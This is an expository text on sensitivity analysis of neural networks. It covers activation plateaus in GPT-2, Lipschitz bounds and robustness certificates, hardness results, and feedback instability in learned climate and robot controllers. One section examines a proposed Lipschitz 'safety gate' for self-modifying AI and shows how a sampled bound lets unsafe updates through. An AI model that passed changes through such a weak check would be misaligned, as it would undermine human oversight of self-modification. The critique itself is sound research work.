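The derivative's prediction may fail for large perturbations. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and rotated them in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. The region where they barely change is called an *activation plateau*. Random vectors with similar statistics had no such plateau around them, so the effect seems specific to activations the model itself produces.

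Part of the flatness comes from measuring change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the square of a small change in the probabilities. Any smooth model therefore gives a curve that starts out flat, since a nudge a tenth as large produces a hundredth of the divergence. This makes a plateau look flatter than it would on a plot of ordinary distance, but it cannot explain the difference between real and random activations.

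In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used ordinary distance and found a similar pattern in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They then moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for the other. The final layer's output stayed close to its value for the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to its value for the second. For prompts with similar meanings, the change was nearly linear in the smallest model. The jumps became sharper with training and with model size, and untrained models showed almost none. Gemma was an exception among the model families they tried.

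Heimersheim and Mendel also reported *sensitive directions*, meaning that moving an activation towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than moving it towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) questioned this result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They pointed out that moving towards a target also subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect by itself. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, in a test on about 2 million tokens, real and random activations with matching statistics had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post saying that he is less confident in its result.

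The corrected experiments still show that a model can respond differently to small and large nudges. For small nudges at layer 6, the distance the final layer moved was proportional to the size of the nudge. The response changed at larger sizes for some directions taken from the errors of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, moving along the error direction had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is 81.6, so the rise began well within the range of ordinary differences between activations.

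A Jacobian also can't describe the shape of a plateau's edge. If the response followed a single Jacobian, all the nudges in a plane that produced equally large responses would lie on an ellipse, because ‖Jd‖² is a quadratic function of d. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the edge in six models of up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations along directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, and along mixtures of two of them, until the response crossed a threshold. The edge bulged outside the ellipse and fitted the curve |a|^p + |b|^p = 1 with p of about 2.3, where a and b are the amounts of each direction as fractions of the amount that breaks the plateau alone. An ellipse has p = 2, and random directions gave about 2.0.

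With p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than it would for an ellipse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this departure as a sign that models suppress noise while staying responsive to meaningful features. They accept that plateaus could have other causes, such as general robustness learned in training.

### Missing the edge

A derivative can be exactly right on a plateau and still give no hint of where the plateau ends. Take the function

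f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 1))),

which stays near 0, rises steeply around x = 1 and levels off near 1. Its slope at x = 0 is 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the first-order formula predicts a change of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a nudge of 1.2. The actual change is 0.98. At x = 1 the slope is 5, more than a hundred million times the slope at 0.

The flat region is also much longer than the region where the derivative is accurate. The slope doubles by x = 0.035, and the formula keeps getting less accurate after that, although the output stays below 0.02 until x = 0.8. The derivative would therefore pass a test across the whole flat region if the test checked only whether the output had changed noticeably. The test should check whether the response is proportional to the nudge.

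For the same reason, ranking directions by their gain at one point may not show which of them reaches an edge first. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) avoids the problem by defining a direction as more sensitive when a smaller nudge along it is enough to cause a sudden change in the output. Finding the size of that nudge takes many runs of the model per direction, while a Jacobian-vector product takes one pass, so the derivative is still useful for choosing which directions to try.

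### Sweeping the perturbation size

Measuring the response at many sizes shows where a derivative applies:

1. Fix the input, the start and end of the map, the direction and the number format. Compute the gain from the exact Jacobian-vector product, in single precision or better.
2. Measure the rounding noise by running the same input with different batch sizes, and by adding nudges close to the smallest that the number format can register.
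3. Apply nudges of increasing size, each two or three times the last, from the rounding threshold up to the typical distance between two real activations.
4. Divide each output change by the size of the nudge and plot the result against size on logarithmic scales. The derivative applies where the curve is level and agrees with the exact product.
5. Take the smallest and largest sizes at which the two agree to within a chosen tolerance, such as 10%. Report the gain together with those sizes.
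6. Keep increasing the nudge past that range, and record separately the size at which the output changes abruptly or the top token flips.

If the output measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, step 4 should divide by the square of the nudge's size. The exponent of 0.993 in *Chaos in reason* comes from a check of this kind.

The lower limit on the size of the nudge depends on the gain. With rounding error of 10⁻⁴, an accuracy of 1% requires a nudge of at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ along a direction with a gain of 615, and at least 0.01 along one with a gain of 1. Along the direction with a singular value of 3 × 10⁻⁹, the nudge would have to be about 3 million, which is far too large, so in practice a sweep in single precision cannot confirm that value. Bfloat16 raises all these limits by a factor of about 65,000. Even the most sensitive direction would then need a nudge of about 1, which may be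 too large for the response to be proportional.

The upper limit varies with the direction and the input. A useful sweep therefore covers the leading singular directions, a few random ones and some differences between real activations, on many inputs. For example, a sweep might find a gain of 40 that is accurate to 10% for nudges between 0.001 and 0.5, and an abrupt change at a nudge of 6. We could use that gain to predict the effect of a nudge of 0.1, but we would have to run the model to find the effect of a nudge of 10.

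## Lipschitz constants and guaranteed bounds

A Jacobian measured at one input cannot rule out an abrupt change a short distance away, but a Lipschitz constant can. The *Lipschitz constant* of a map f over a region is the smallest number L for which

‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖y − x‖

holds for every pair of points x and y in the region. The constant is *global* if the region contains every possible input, and *local* if the region is smaller, such as all images within a short distance of one photograph.

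The steep function from the previous section, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 1))), has a slope of only 4 × 10⁻⁸ at 0, but its global Lipschitz constant is 5, the slope at x = 1. This constant guarantees that a nudge from 0 of less than 0.1 changes the output by less than 0.5. The output doesn't change by that much until the nudge reaches 1, so the guarantee is correct but conservative by a factor of ten. A local constant gives a tighter bound. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is about 0.0009, which guarantees that a nudge from 0 to anywhere in that interval changes the output by less than 0.0005.

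### The largest Jacobian in a region

If a region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches there. The change in output between two points is the sum of many small changes along the line that joins them:

f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x))(y − x) dt.

No part of the line between two inputs can contribute a gain above the Jacobian's largest spectral norm. A small enough perturbation along the top singular direction, starting where the norm is largest, produces a gain arbitrarily close to that bound.

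Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give this result for smooth functions with one output. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend it to several outputs and to the points where ReLU networks are not differentiable. They state it for any open region, but it can fail when the region is not convex. For example, if f is 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate one, its derivative is 0 throughout, yet its output differs between the two. Their calculations use convex regions, so this error does not affect them.

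A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Lipschitz constant on a region is the largest spectral norm among the linear pieces that overlap that region. The number of pieces is finite, but a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs acting on 10 inputs can produce about 19 trillion.

### From a constant to a certificate

Suppose a classifier's top score is 2 above the runner-up's, and the map from the input to that gap has a Lipschitz constant of 10. A change of size s to the input can shrink the gap by at most 10s, so no change smaller than 2/10 = 0.2 can put the runner-up ahead. This guarantee is called a *certificate*, and 0.2 is its radius. With more than two classes, the certificate's radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for each rival class.

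Three details can make the radius smaller:

- If L is the constant for the whole vector of scores, the constant for the gap can be as large as √2 × L, because two scores can move in opposite directions.
- If the constant is local, the certificate cannot extend past the region. A constant computed within 0.1 of the input certifies at most 0.1, however wide the gap.
- The calculation assumes exact arithmetic. If rounding can shift the computed gap by 0.1 on each run, the radius falls from 0.2 to 0.18.

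Sampling cannot supply the Lipschitz constant, because the largest Jacobian norm in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest in the region. If the true constant is 10 and the largest sampled norm is 5.8, the calculation gives a radius of 0.34, even though an input 0.25 away may get a different answer. An upper bound on the constant makes the radius too short, but no change to the input within that radius alters the answer.

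An upper bound can be too loose to be useful. The Lipschitz constant of a sequence of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If twelve layers each have a constant of 2, the bound is 4,096, and a gap of 2 certifies a radius of only 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. A constant of 2 is modest for a transformer layer, because the identity path alone contributes 1 to each layer's bound.

The layers of Farid's 12-layer Pythia model do not all amplify the same directions, and the product of their gains was at least 10¹³. A Lipschitz bound that large on the score gap would certify a radius of only 2 × 10⁻¹³.

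### Computing an upper bound

The cheapest method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices by the constants of the activation functions, which are 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Consider the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. Its constant is 1. Its two weight matrices are the column (1, 1) and the row (1, −1), each with a norm of √2, so the product is 2. The product is too high because it ignores the minus sign, which makes the two ReLUs cancel when both are on.

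A *semidefinite program* accounts for such interactions. When the input of a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. The program gives each of these inequalities an adjustable weight and searches for the smallest L that they jointly imply. It is called "semidefinite" because the search requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. For the network above, the program gives exactly 1.

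The computation these programs require rises steeply with the number of ReLUs. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, describe theirs as intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input and bound its Lipschitz constant instead. They also derive a test that can confirm when the bound equals the true constant.

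Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, LipMIP, gives every ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. Constraints reproduce the network's forward pass and its derivative, and a standard solver looks for the on-off pattern with the largest derivative. The solver saves time by discarding groups of patterns that cannot exceed the largest derivative found so far, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Stopping the solver early gives a valid upper bound, as does a much faster linear program that lets the on-off variables take any value from 0 to 1.

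Bound propagation is even faster. It determines which ReLUs must stay on or off throughout the region, allows the others any slope from 0 to 1, and carries the resulting ranges back through the layers.

Jordan and Dimakis compared these methods on two kinds of small network. One had 60 ReLUs and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with each pixel allowed to vary by up to 0.1. The other had 70 ReLUs and worked on synthetic data, with each of its ten inputs ranging from 0 to 1.

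| Method | Result | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
| Exact search (LipMIP) | Exact | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| Linear program | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| Bound propagation (FastLip) | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| Semidefinite program (LipSDP) | Upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
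| Product of norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

The errors on digits would reduce a true radius of 0.2 to 0.14 with the linear program and to 0.06 with the product of norms. The ranking of the methods depends on the input region. When the pixels can vary only a little, most ReLUs probably stay on or stay off, which helps the linear program and bound propagation. Both methods lose much of that advantage when the inputs range widely. LipSDP bounds only the global constant, and only in the Euclidean norm, so a test of local constants in a different norm puts it at a disadvantage.

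Exact search took a minute for 60 ReLUs, and Jordan and Dimakis doubt that it will scale to networks with millions of parameters. It is mainly useful for checking other methods and claims. On synthetic data, they found that the true Lipschitz constant rose during training and that the upper bounds became less accurate. Penalizing large weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, gave a higher constant than no penalty. Training on adversarial examples lowered the constant most.

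### Hardness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

No method is likely to be both exact and fast for every network. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025).

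These results concern the worst case, and the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute for some restricted designs. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for networks whose output is a convex function of the input, when the size of a change is measured by summing the absolute values of its entries.

Jordan and Dimakis proved a stronger result about approximation, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. Their theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, so the theorem as stated is no longer supported.

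The theorem can be repaired. Its proof converts the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected into a question about a network's derivative. Zuckerman proved in 2007 that approximating this graph problem to the same accuracy is NP-hard, so the conversion gives the same conclusion under the weaker but still unproven assumption that P ≠ NP.

The refutation undermines one claim by Froese and colleagues, that checking every linear piece is essentially the fastest possible method. A much faster method may exist, although their NP-hardness results stand. The new 3-SAT algorithm will not help anyone certify a network. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

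### Attention

Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but the softmax inside it is not the reason, since softmax has a constant of 1/2. If p is the vector of probabilities, the Jacobian of softmax is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The absolute values in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. For a symmetric matrix, the largest such sum bounds the spectral norm, so the norm is also at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 when two answers each have probability 1/2. Any Lipschitz bound on a model's scores therefore gives a bound half as large on its probabilities. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work had put the softmax constant at 1.

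Attention that computes its scores by multiplying token vectors together has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Take three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, r and −r, and let each score be the product of two tokens. The first token's scores are all 0, so it gives the three tokens equal weight and its output is 0. Raising the first token's value slightly shifts weight towards r and away from −r. The derivative of the first token's output with respect to its own value is (1 + 2r²)/3, which is 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100, and it grows without limit as r increases.

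A bound exists once the tokens have a maximum length. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, give one from earlier work by Castin and colleagues. For one attention head and n tokens of length at most r, the constant is at most

√3 ‖W_v‖ √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where W_v is the matrix that produces the values and A is the matrix that turns a pair of tokens into a score. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens, much like the gains that Jaca and colleagues measured. A second bound does not depend on n at all, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖r²). If both matrices have a norm of 1 and there are 1,000 tokens, the first bound is 122 and the second 30 for r = 1. For r = 10, the first is about 11,000 and the second about 10⁸⁹.

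Normalization limits the length of the tokens that attention receives, typically to 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, before any learned scaling. With tokens of that length and matrices of norm 1, the first bound is about 450,000 for a single head. Normalization also has a large worst-case gain, because it magnifies very short vectors. Software adds a small constant to the mean square to prevent division by zero, often 10⁻⁵, which caps the gain at 316. Residual vectors are usually far too long for the gain to come near that cap, but a global bound has to allow for it, and four normalizations at the cap multiply the bound by 10 billion.

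### Networks built to have small constants

Another approach is to design each layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1. Any number of these layers in sequence then also has a constant of at most 1. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, do this for a transformer. Their feedforward layer is

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

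Its Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix that marks the active ReLUs. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its spectral norm is at most 1.

Their attention layer uses the same idea. It subtracts a small multiple of the attention output from the token, and it uses one matrix for both scores and values, whereas an ordinary transformer learns separate matrices. The guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1 applies only to changes in the token being processed. For changes in the rest of the prompt, the constant is finite but depends on the network's depth and the range of its inputs.

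Furuya and colleagues prove that these transformers can approximate any function that obeys the same limits, so the design adds no restrictions beyond them. The proof does not cover how well such a model learns from data.

In experiments, language models trained to have small Lipschitz bounds have been much less accurate. Newhouse and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, enforced bounds by capping the norms of the models' weights. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. This shows that the available bounds cannot certify that an accurate language model has low sensitivity. It does not show that accurate models must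 be extremely sensitive, because the model's true Lipschitz constant could be far smaller than the bound.

Some loss of accuracy or certified radius is unavoidable when the right answer changes over a short distance. If two inputs 0.01 apart belong to different classes, a classifier that labels both correctly can't have a certified radius above 0.005 at both. The Jacobian penalty that Hoffman and colleagues used did not reduce accuracy on handwritten digits, but it reduces sensitivity only around the training examples and guarantees nothing elsewhere.

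### A safety guarantee for GPT-2

A Lipschitz bound can also cover changes to a model's parameters instead of its input. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes using such a bound as a gate for AI systems that modify themselves. The gate starts from a model that has passed a safety test with margin m. If the test result changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space, every model within a distance m/L must also pass, and the gate can accept it without another test.

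Scrivens contrasts the distance rule with a gate that classifies proposed changes as safe or unsafe from their features. When the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, such a classifier can reject every unsafe change only by also rejecting every safe one. The distance rule can reject every unsafe change and still accept some safe ones, provided that L is a true upper bound.

Scrivens tried the gate on GPT-2, fine-tuning 147,456 added parameters. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts held-out text, stayed below 32.6. The fine-tuned model scored 16.3, which left a margin of 16.3. To estimate L, Scrivens changed the parameters along 100 random directions, took the largest rate of change in perplexity, and multiplied it by a safety factor of 5, which gave 0.168. All 50 models tested inside the certified distance passed.

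The paper calls this guarantee "conditional" on the estimate, but the estimate is unreliable. Perplexity is a single number, so at any point it has only one sensitive direction, its gradient. A random direction in 147,456 dimensions has a typical component of 1/384 along the gradient, and the largest of 100 such components is usually about 1/142. If perplexity responds roughly linearly to small changes, the true rate is about 142 times the largest one measured, and a safety factor of 5 leaves the estimate about 28 times too low. One backward pass would have given the exact gradient at the starting point, though not its maximum size over the whole region.

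The certified distance may still be safe, mainly because Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. Dividing the margin by L gives 97. At 2.53, the guarantee holds as long as the true constant is below 6.4, which is 38 times the estimate. Inside the region, perplexity rose by at most about 0.05 where the bound allowed 0.43, which suggests that the bound is loose. Scrivens takes the same nearly unchanged margin, at least 16.26, as a sign that the bound is tight.

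Scrivens also derives a formula for L that needs no sampling, and lists a safe distance of 0.00018 per layer for GPT-2, enough for 3.5 steps of fine-tuning. The derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the constants of all later layers, but the listed distances match a calculation that omits the later layers' constants. If each of the 11 layers after the first had a constant of 2, including them would make the first layer's distance 2,048 times smaller.

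A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), compares proven bounds with an estimate on a much smaller system, a controller with 240 parameters. Two proven bounds were 13 and 378 times the estimated rate, so the certified distance shrinks by the same factors. The paper also reports an estimate failing on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. One of five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, whereas a true upper bound would have allowed none.

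The same paper applied the gate to Qwen2.5-7B, using adversarial prompts as the safety test. With 10 prompts, the gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps without a test, and the model passed all 42 tests it took. With 50 prompts, the gate accepted 151 steps without a test, but the model failed 20 of 49 tests and ended training unsafe. If the margin is the share of prompts that the model handles safely, it has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps when a response changes.

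Scrivens argues that finding a valid Lipschitz constant is an engineering problem, whereas a classifier's errors are mathematically unavoidable. That is fair when the bound is proven. But the GPT-2 gate uses an estimate from random samples, and nobody has calculated the probability that the estimate is wrong, so for now the gate is closer to a classifier than to a proven bound.

### What the bounds leave out

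A certificate applies only within its radius, and for language models most real changes fall outside it. In the middle of GPT-2 Small, two activations from ordinary text are on average 81.6 apart, so a radius of 0.2 would cover almost none of the differences that real text produces. The smallest edit a user can make is to replace one token, so a certificate at the embedding layer covers no possible edit unless its radius exceeds the distance between two token embeddings. Certificates are more useful for continuous inputs, such as images and sensor readings, where small changes do occur.

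A certificate also doesn't depend on whether the original answer was good. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an unlimited radius. A misread stop sign can have as wide a score gap, and therefore as large a radius, as a correctly read one. In the GPT-2 test, a model that wrote dangerous instructions fluently could keep its perplexity low and count as safe. Researchers who certify classifiers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size.

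## Instability in a feedback loop

A model with a small, certified gain can still destabilize the system it runs in. The certificate covers one pass from input to output. When the model is a climate component or a robot controller, its output changes the surroundings that produce its next input, so whether a disturbance grows depends on both the model and its surroundings.

### The loop as one matrix

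Let x be a small deviation of the environment from a steady state. Without any response from the model, the deviation one time step later would be Ax, where A now stands for the environment. The model reads x and changes its output by Jx. If the matrix B describes how that output acts on the environment, the deviation one step later is

x' = Ax + BJx = (A + BJ)x.

Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of A + BJ has magnitude below 1, and some grow if any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1. In continuous time, where x' is the rate of change of x, small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

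In the scalar case with A = 0.9 and B = 1, the environment alone shrinks any deviation by a tenth per step. A model with J = 0.2 shrinks every nudge to a fifth of its size, but the loop multiplies deviations by 1.1 per step, so they grow. A model with J = −1.5 amplifies nudges, but the loop multiplies deviations by −0.6 per step, so they fade.

With two variables, the loop can be unstable although neither part feeds back on itself. Let the variables be the moisture high in the atmosphere and the speed of rising air. In the environment, both lose half their value per step, and rising air carries moisture up. The model responds to moisture aloft by adding heat, which makes air rise, with gain g. Then

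A + BJ = [[0.5, 1], [g, 0.5]],

and the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± √g. At g = 0.36 they are 1.1 and −0.1, so the loop is unstable. At g = −0.36 they are 0.5 ± 0.6i, both 0.78 in size, and the loop is stable. The model's worst-case gain is 0.36 in both cases, so no measurement of the size of J could tell them apart.

These eigenvalues describe behaviour near a steady state. If the system keeps moving, J changes with its state, and the long-run growth rate of small perturbations is the Lyapunov exponent of the whole loop.

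### A network that crashed a climate model

A loop much like the two-variable example stopped an early attempt to put a neural network inside a climate model. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often 100 kilometres or more across. Storm clouds are smaller than that, so the models need an approximate rule for how clouds heat and dry each box. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network to supply this rule. They used data from a simulation of an ocean-covered planet on a 4-kilometre grid, averaged over boxes 160 kilometres wide. For each height in a column of air, the network took the temperature and humidity as input and predicted the heating and moistening.

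Networks trained this way were stable in a single column with the surrounding winds fixed in advance. In the full model, where heating changes the winds, the simulation crashed within days. The instability came from the winds' response to heating, which the single-column test left out.

The Jacobian showed the cause. An extra gram of water vapour per kilogram of air about 12 kilometres up made the network dry all the air below by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day. This is physically absurd because storms start near the surface. But storms carry moisture upwards, so moisture aloft is closely correlated with rain in the training data, and the network used the effect as if it were the cause. In the full model, moisture aloft then made the network predict rain and heating, the heating made air rise, and the rising air carried up more moisture.

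Brenowitz and Bretherton retrained the network without humidity above about 6 kilometres or temperature above about 11 kilometres. The new version ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Over ten-day forecasts, its errors in temperature and humidity were half those of the same climate model without the network. Removing the instability did not make the simulated climate correct, however, because the main overturning circulation of the tropics fell to about half its proper strength.

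### Coupling the Jacobian to waves

The Jacobian showed a suspicious response, but not whether it would cause a crash. In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) therefore computed the eigenvalues of the feedback loop. They replaced the full atmosphere with simplified gravity waves, in which rising air cools, sinks back and overshoots. They chose gravity waves because these are the fastest motions in large-scale atmospheric dynamics and because earlier hand-written cloud rules had produced false storms by interacting with them.

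The state lists humidity q, heat content s and vertical wind w at every height. For a wave with k radians per metre, the equations are, in outline,

- dq/dt = M_qq q + M_qs s − q̄_z w
- ds/dt = M_sq q + M_ss s − s̄_z w
- dw/dt = k²Gs − w/(5 days)

The four M blocks make up the network's Jacobian, and the other terms describe the environment. The terms q̄_z and s̄_z are the rates at which background humidity and heat content change with height. Vertical wind carries this humidity and heat up or down. G converts warmth into upward acceleration, and the last term is friction.

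Each eigenvalue λ of this system describes one wave. The real part of λ is the wave's growth rate, and the imaginary part divided by k gives its speed. Repeating the calculation for many wavelengths takes far less computation than running a climate model.

The original network supported a wave 6,283 kilometres long that travelled at 44 metres per second and grew at a rate of 1.29 per day, or by a factor of 3.6 each day. Brenowitz and colleagues then set the Jacobian's entries for upper-level humidity, temperature or both to zero.

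| Upper-level inputs kept | Top speed among growing waves | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | No result |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | No result |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Did not crash |

All four cases also had growing waves that stood still. In the case with neither upper-level input, one was 628 kilometres long and grew by a factor of 2.7 about every three days. At that rate it would grow almost 10¹⁴-fold in 100 days, so nonlinear effects presumably limit such waves in the full simulation. The waves may not be errors, because they resemble a known process in which moist regions become moister and clouds gather into clusters. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore looked for growing waves that moved faster than 5 metres per second as the sign of a coming crash.

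The comparison in the table is slightly indirect because the wave calculation used the original network's Jacobian with entries deleted, while the simulation that did not fail used a retrained network.

### Same architecture, different outcomes

A harder test used a second pair of networks, each with nine layers of 256 units. Both were trained on about 140 million examples, this time from a climate model that runs a small cloud simulation inside each of its columns. One network ran inside the climate model for several simulated years, while the other crashed every simulation within 2 to 15 days. The unstable network had been trained on data from larger cloud simulations and tuned with less effort. Since the two had the same architecture, architecture alone does not determine stability.

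At first the method could not distinguish the stable network from the unstable one, because their Jacobians were so noisy that even the stable network appeared to support growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second, close to the speed of sound. To reduce the noise, Brenowitz and colleagues multiplied every input by a slightly different random factor, computed the Jacobian for each altered input, and averaged the results. With random changes of 1%, the stable network had only a few slowly growing waves, while the unstable one had many that travelled at 5 to 20 metres per second and grew at about 1 per day. At that rate, a disturbance 1% as large as ordinary weather would grow to the size of ordinary weather in under five days, which fits the observed crashes.

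Ostrow and colleagues' results suggest that averaging Jacobians can hide instability, but there was a clear reason to do it here: the disturbances in a climate simulation are much larger than the range over which the noisy derivative holds. The averaged Jacobian may therefore better describe the response to them.

The averaging also gave a way to delay the crashes. Removing the upper-level inputs had not helped the unstable network, which still crashed after about three days. The wave calculation predicted that larger random changes to the inputs would suppress the fast waves, with a sharp drop near 16%. Brenowitz and colleagues then gave the network 128 randomly altered copies of each column's input and passed the average prediction to the climate model. No simulation lasted more than 21 days with changes of 15% or less, but simulations with 20% changes ran for much longer. This is a fair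 test of the calculation because the average of the Jacobians is almost exactly the Jacobian of the averaged network. Brenowitz and colleagues do not recommend this method as a general cure, since such large changes push inputs outside the network's training data.

Jacobian analysis succeeded here, but the result rests on few networks, and the 5-metre threshold came from the same networks it is used to explain. For the second pair, Brenowitz and colleagues also computed the Jacobian at a state they had found by tracing a crash backwards, so the calculation was partly a diagnosis after the fact. An engineer checking a new network would not know which state to examine.

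Later researchers have made stable networks much easier to obtain. *On the importance of learning non-local dynamics for stable data-driven climate modeling* (2024) reports that, for networks that predict the drag of gravity waves on the wind, the receptive field is another warning sign that can be checked without a coupled run. The receptive field is the range of heights that can influence each output, or equivalently the band of the Jacobian that can be nonzero. In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024), all the simulations with U-Nets, a design that combines fine and coarse detail, completed a full year, while some with simpler networks did not. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), which followed a public competition, found that several quite different designs could run stably with realistic geography.

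Accuracy on stored data remains a poor guide to how a network behaves in the loop. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, giving the networks more input variables always improved their accuracy on stored data, but in coupled runs it helped some designs and harmed others. The tropics were also too dry in the coupled runs.

### Control policies

In robotics, the learned part of the loop is a *control policy*, which converts sensor readings into motor commands. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the resulting loops are chaotic. They used three standard algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) to train policies on seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, making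 a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run.

For each policy, they moved the starting state by 10⁻⁴ along each dimension and followed the differences for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten. They averaged over 20 starting states and trained every policy three times. When the controller did nothing, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents in the three simple tasks, so nearby runs converged. All three algorithms gave positive exponents for the walker and the cheetah, even though these policies earned high rewards.

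Young and Pugeault call a loop chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum of all its exponents is negative. A system can meet this criterion even if its motion is unbounded. For example, the map diag(2, 0.1) has exponents 0.69 and −2.30, but almost all its trajectories diverge to infinity. The conclusion is still reasonable for these robots, because gravity and the joints limit everything except the distance travelled.

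Young and Pugeault's remedy uses the internal simulator that Dreamer V3 learns to plan ahead. The simulator is random, so they had it predict three futures from each state and added the spread among them to the training penalty. The table gives the results, with rewards out of 1,000.

| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, penalized | Reward, standard | Reward, penalized | Reward with noisy sensors |
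|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 | Not tested |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 | Better |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 | Better |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 | Similar |
| Walker walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 | Better |
| Walker run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 | Better |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 | Similar |

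The penalty lowered the exponent in six of seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. For the standing walker, a small difference took about 11 steps to double, up from about 4 without the penalty.

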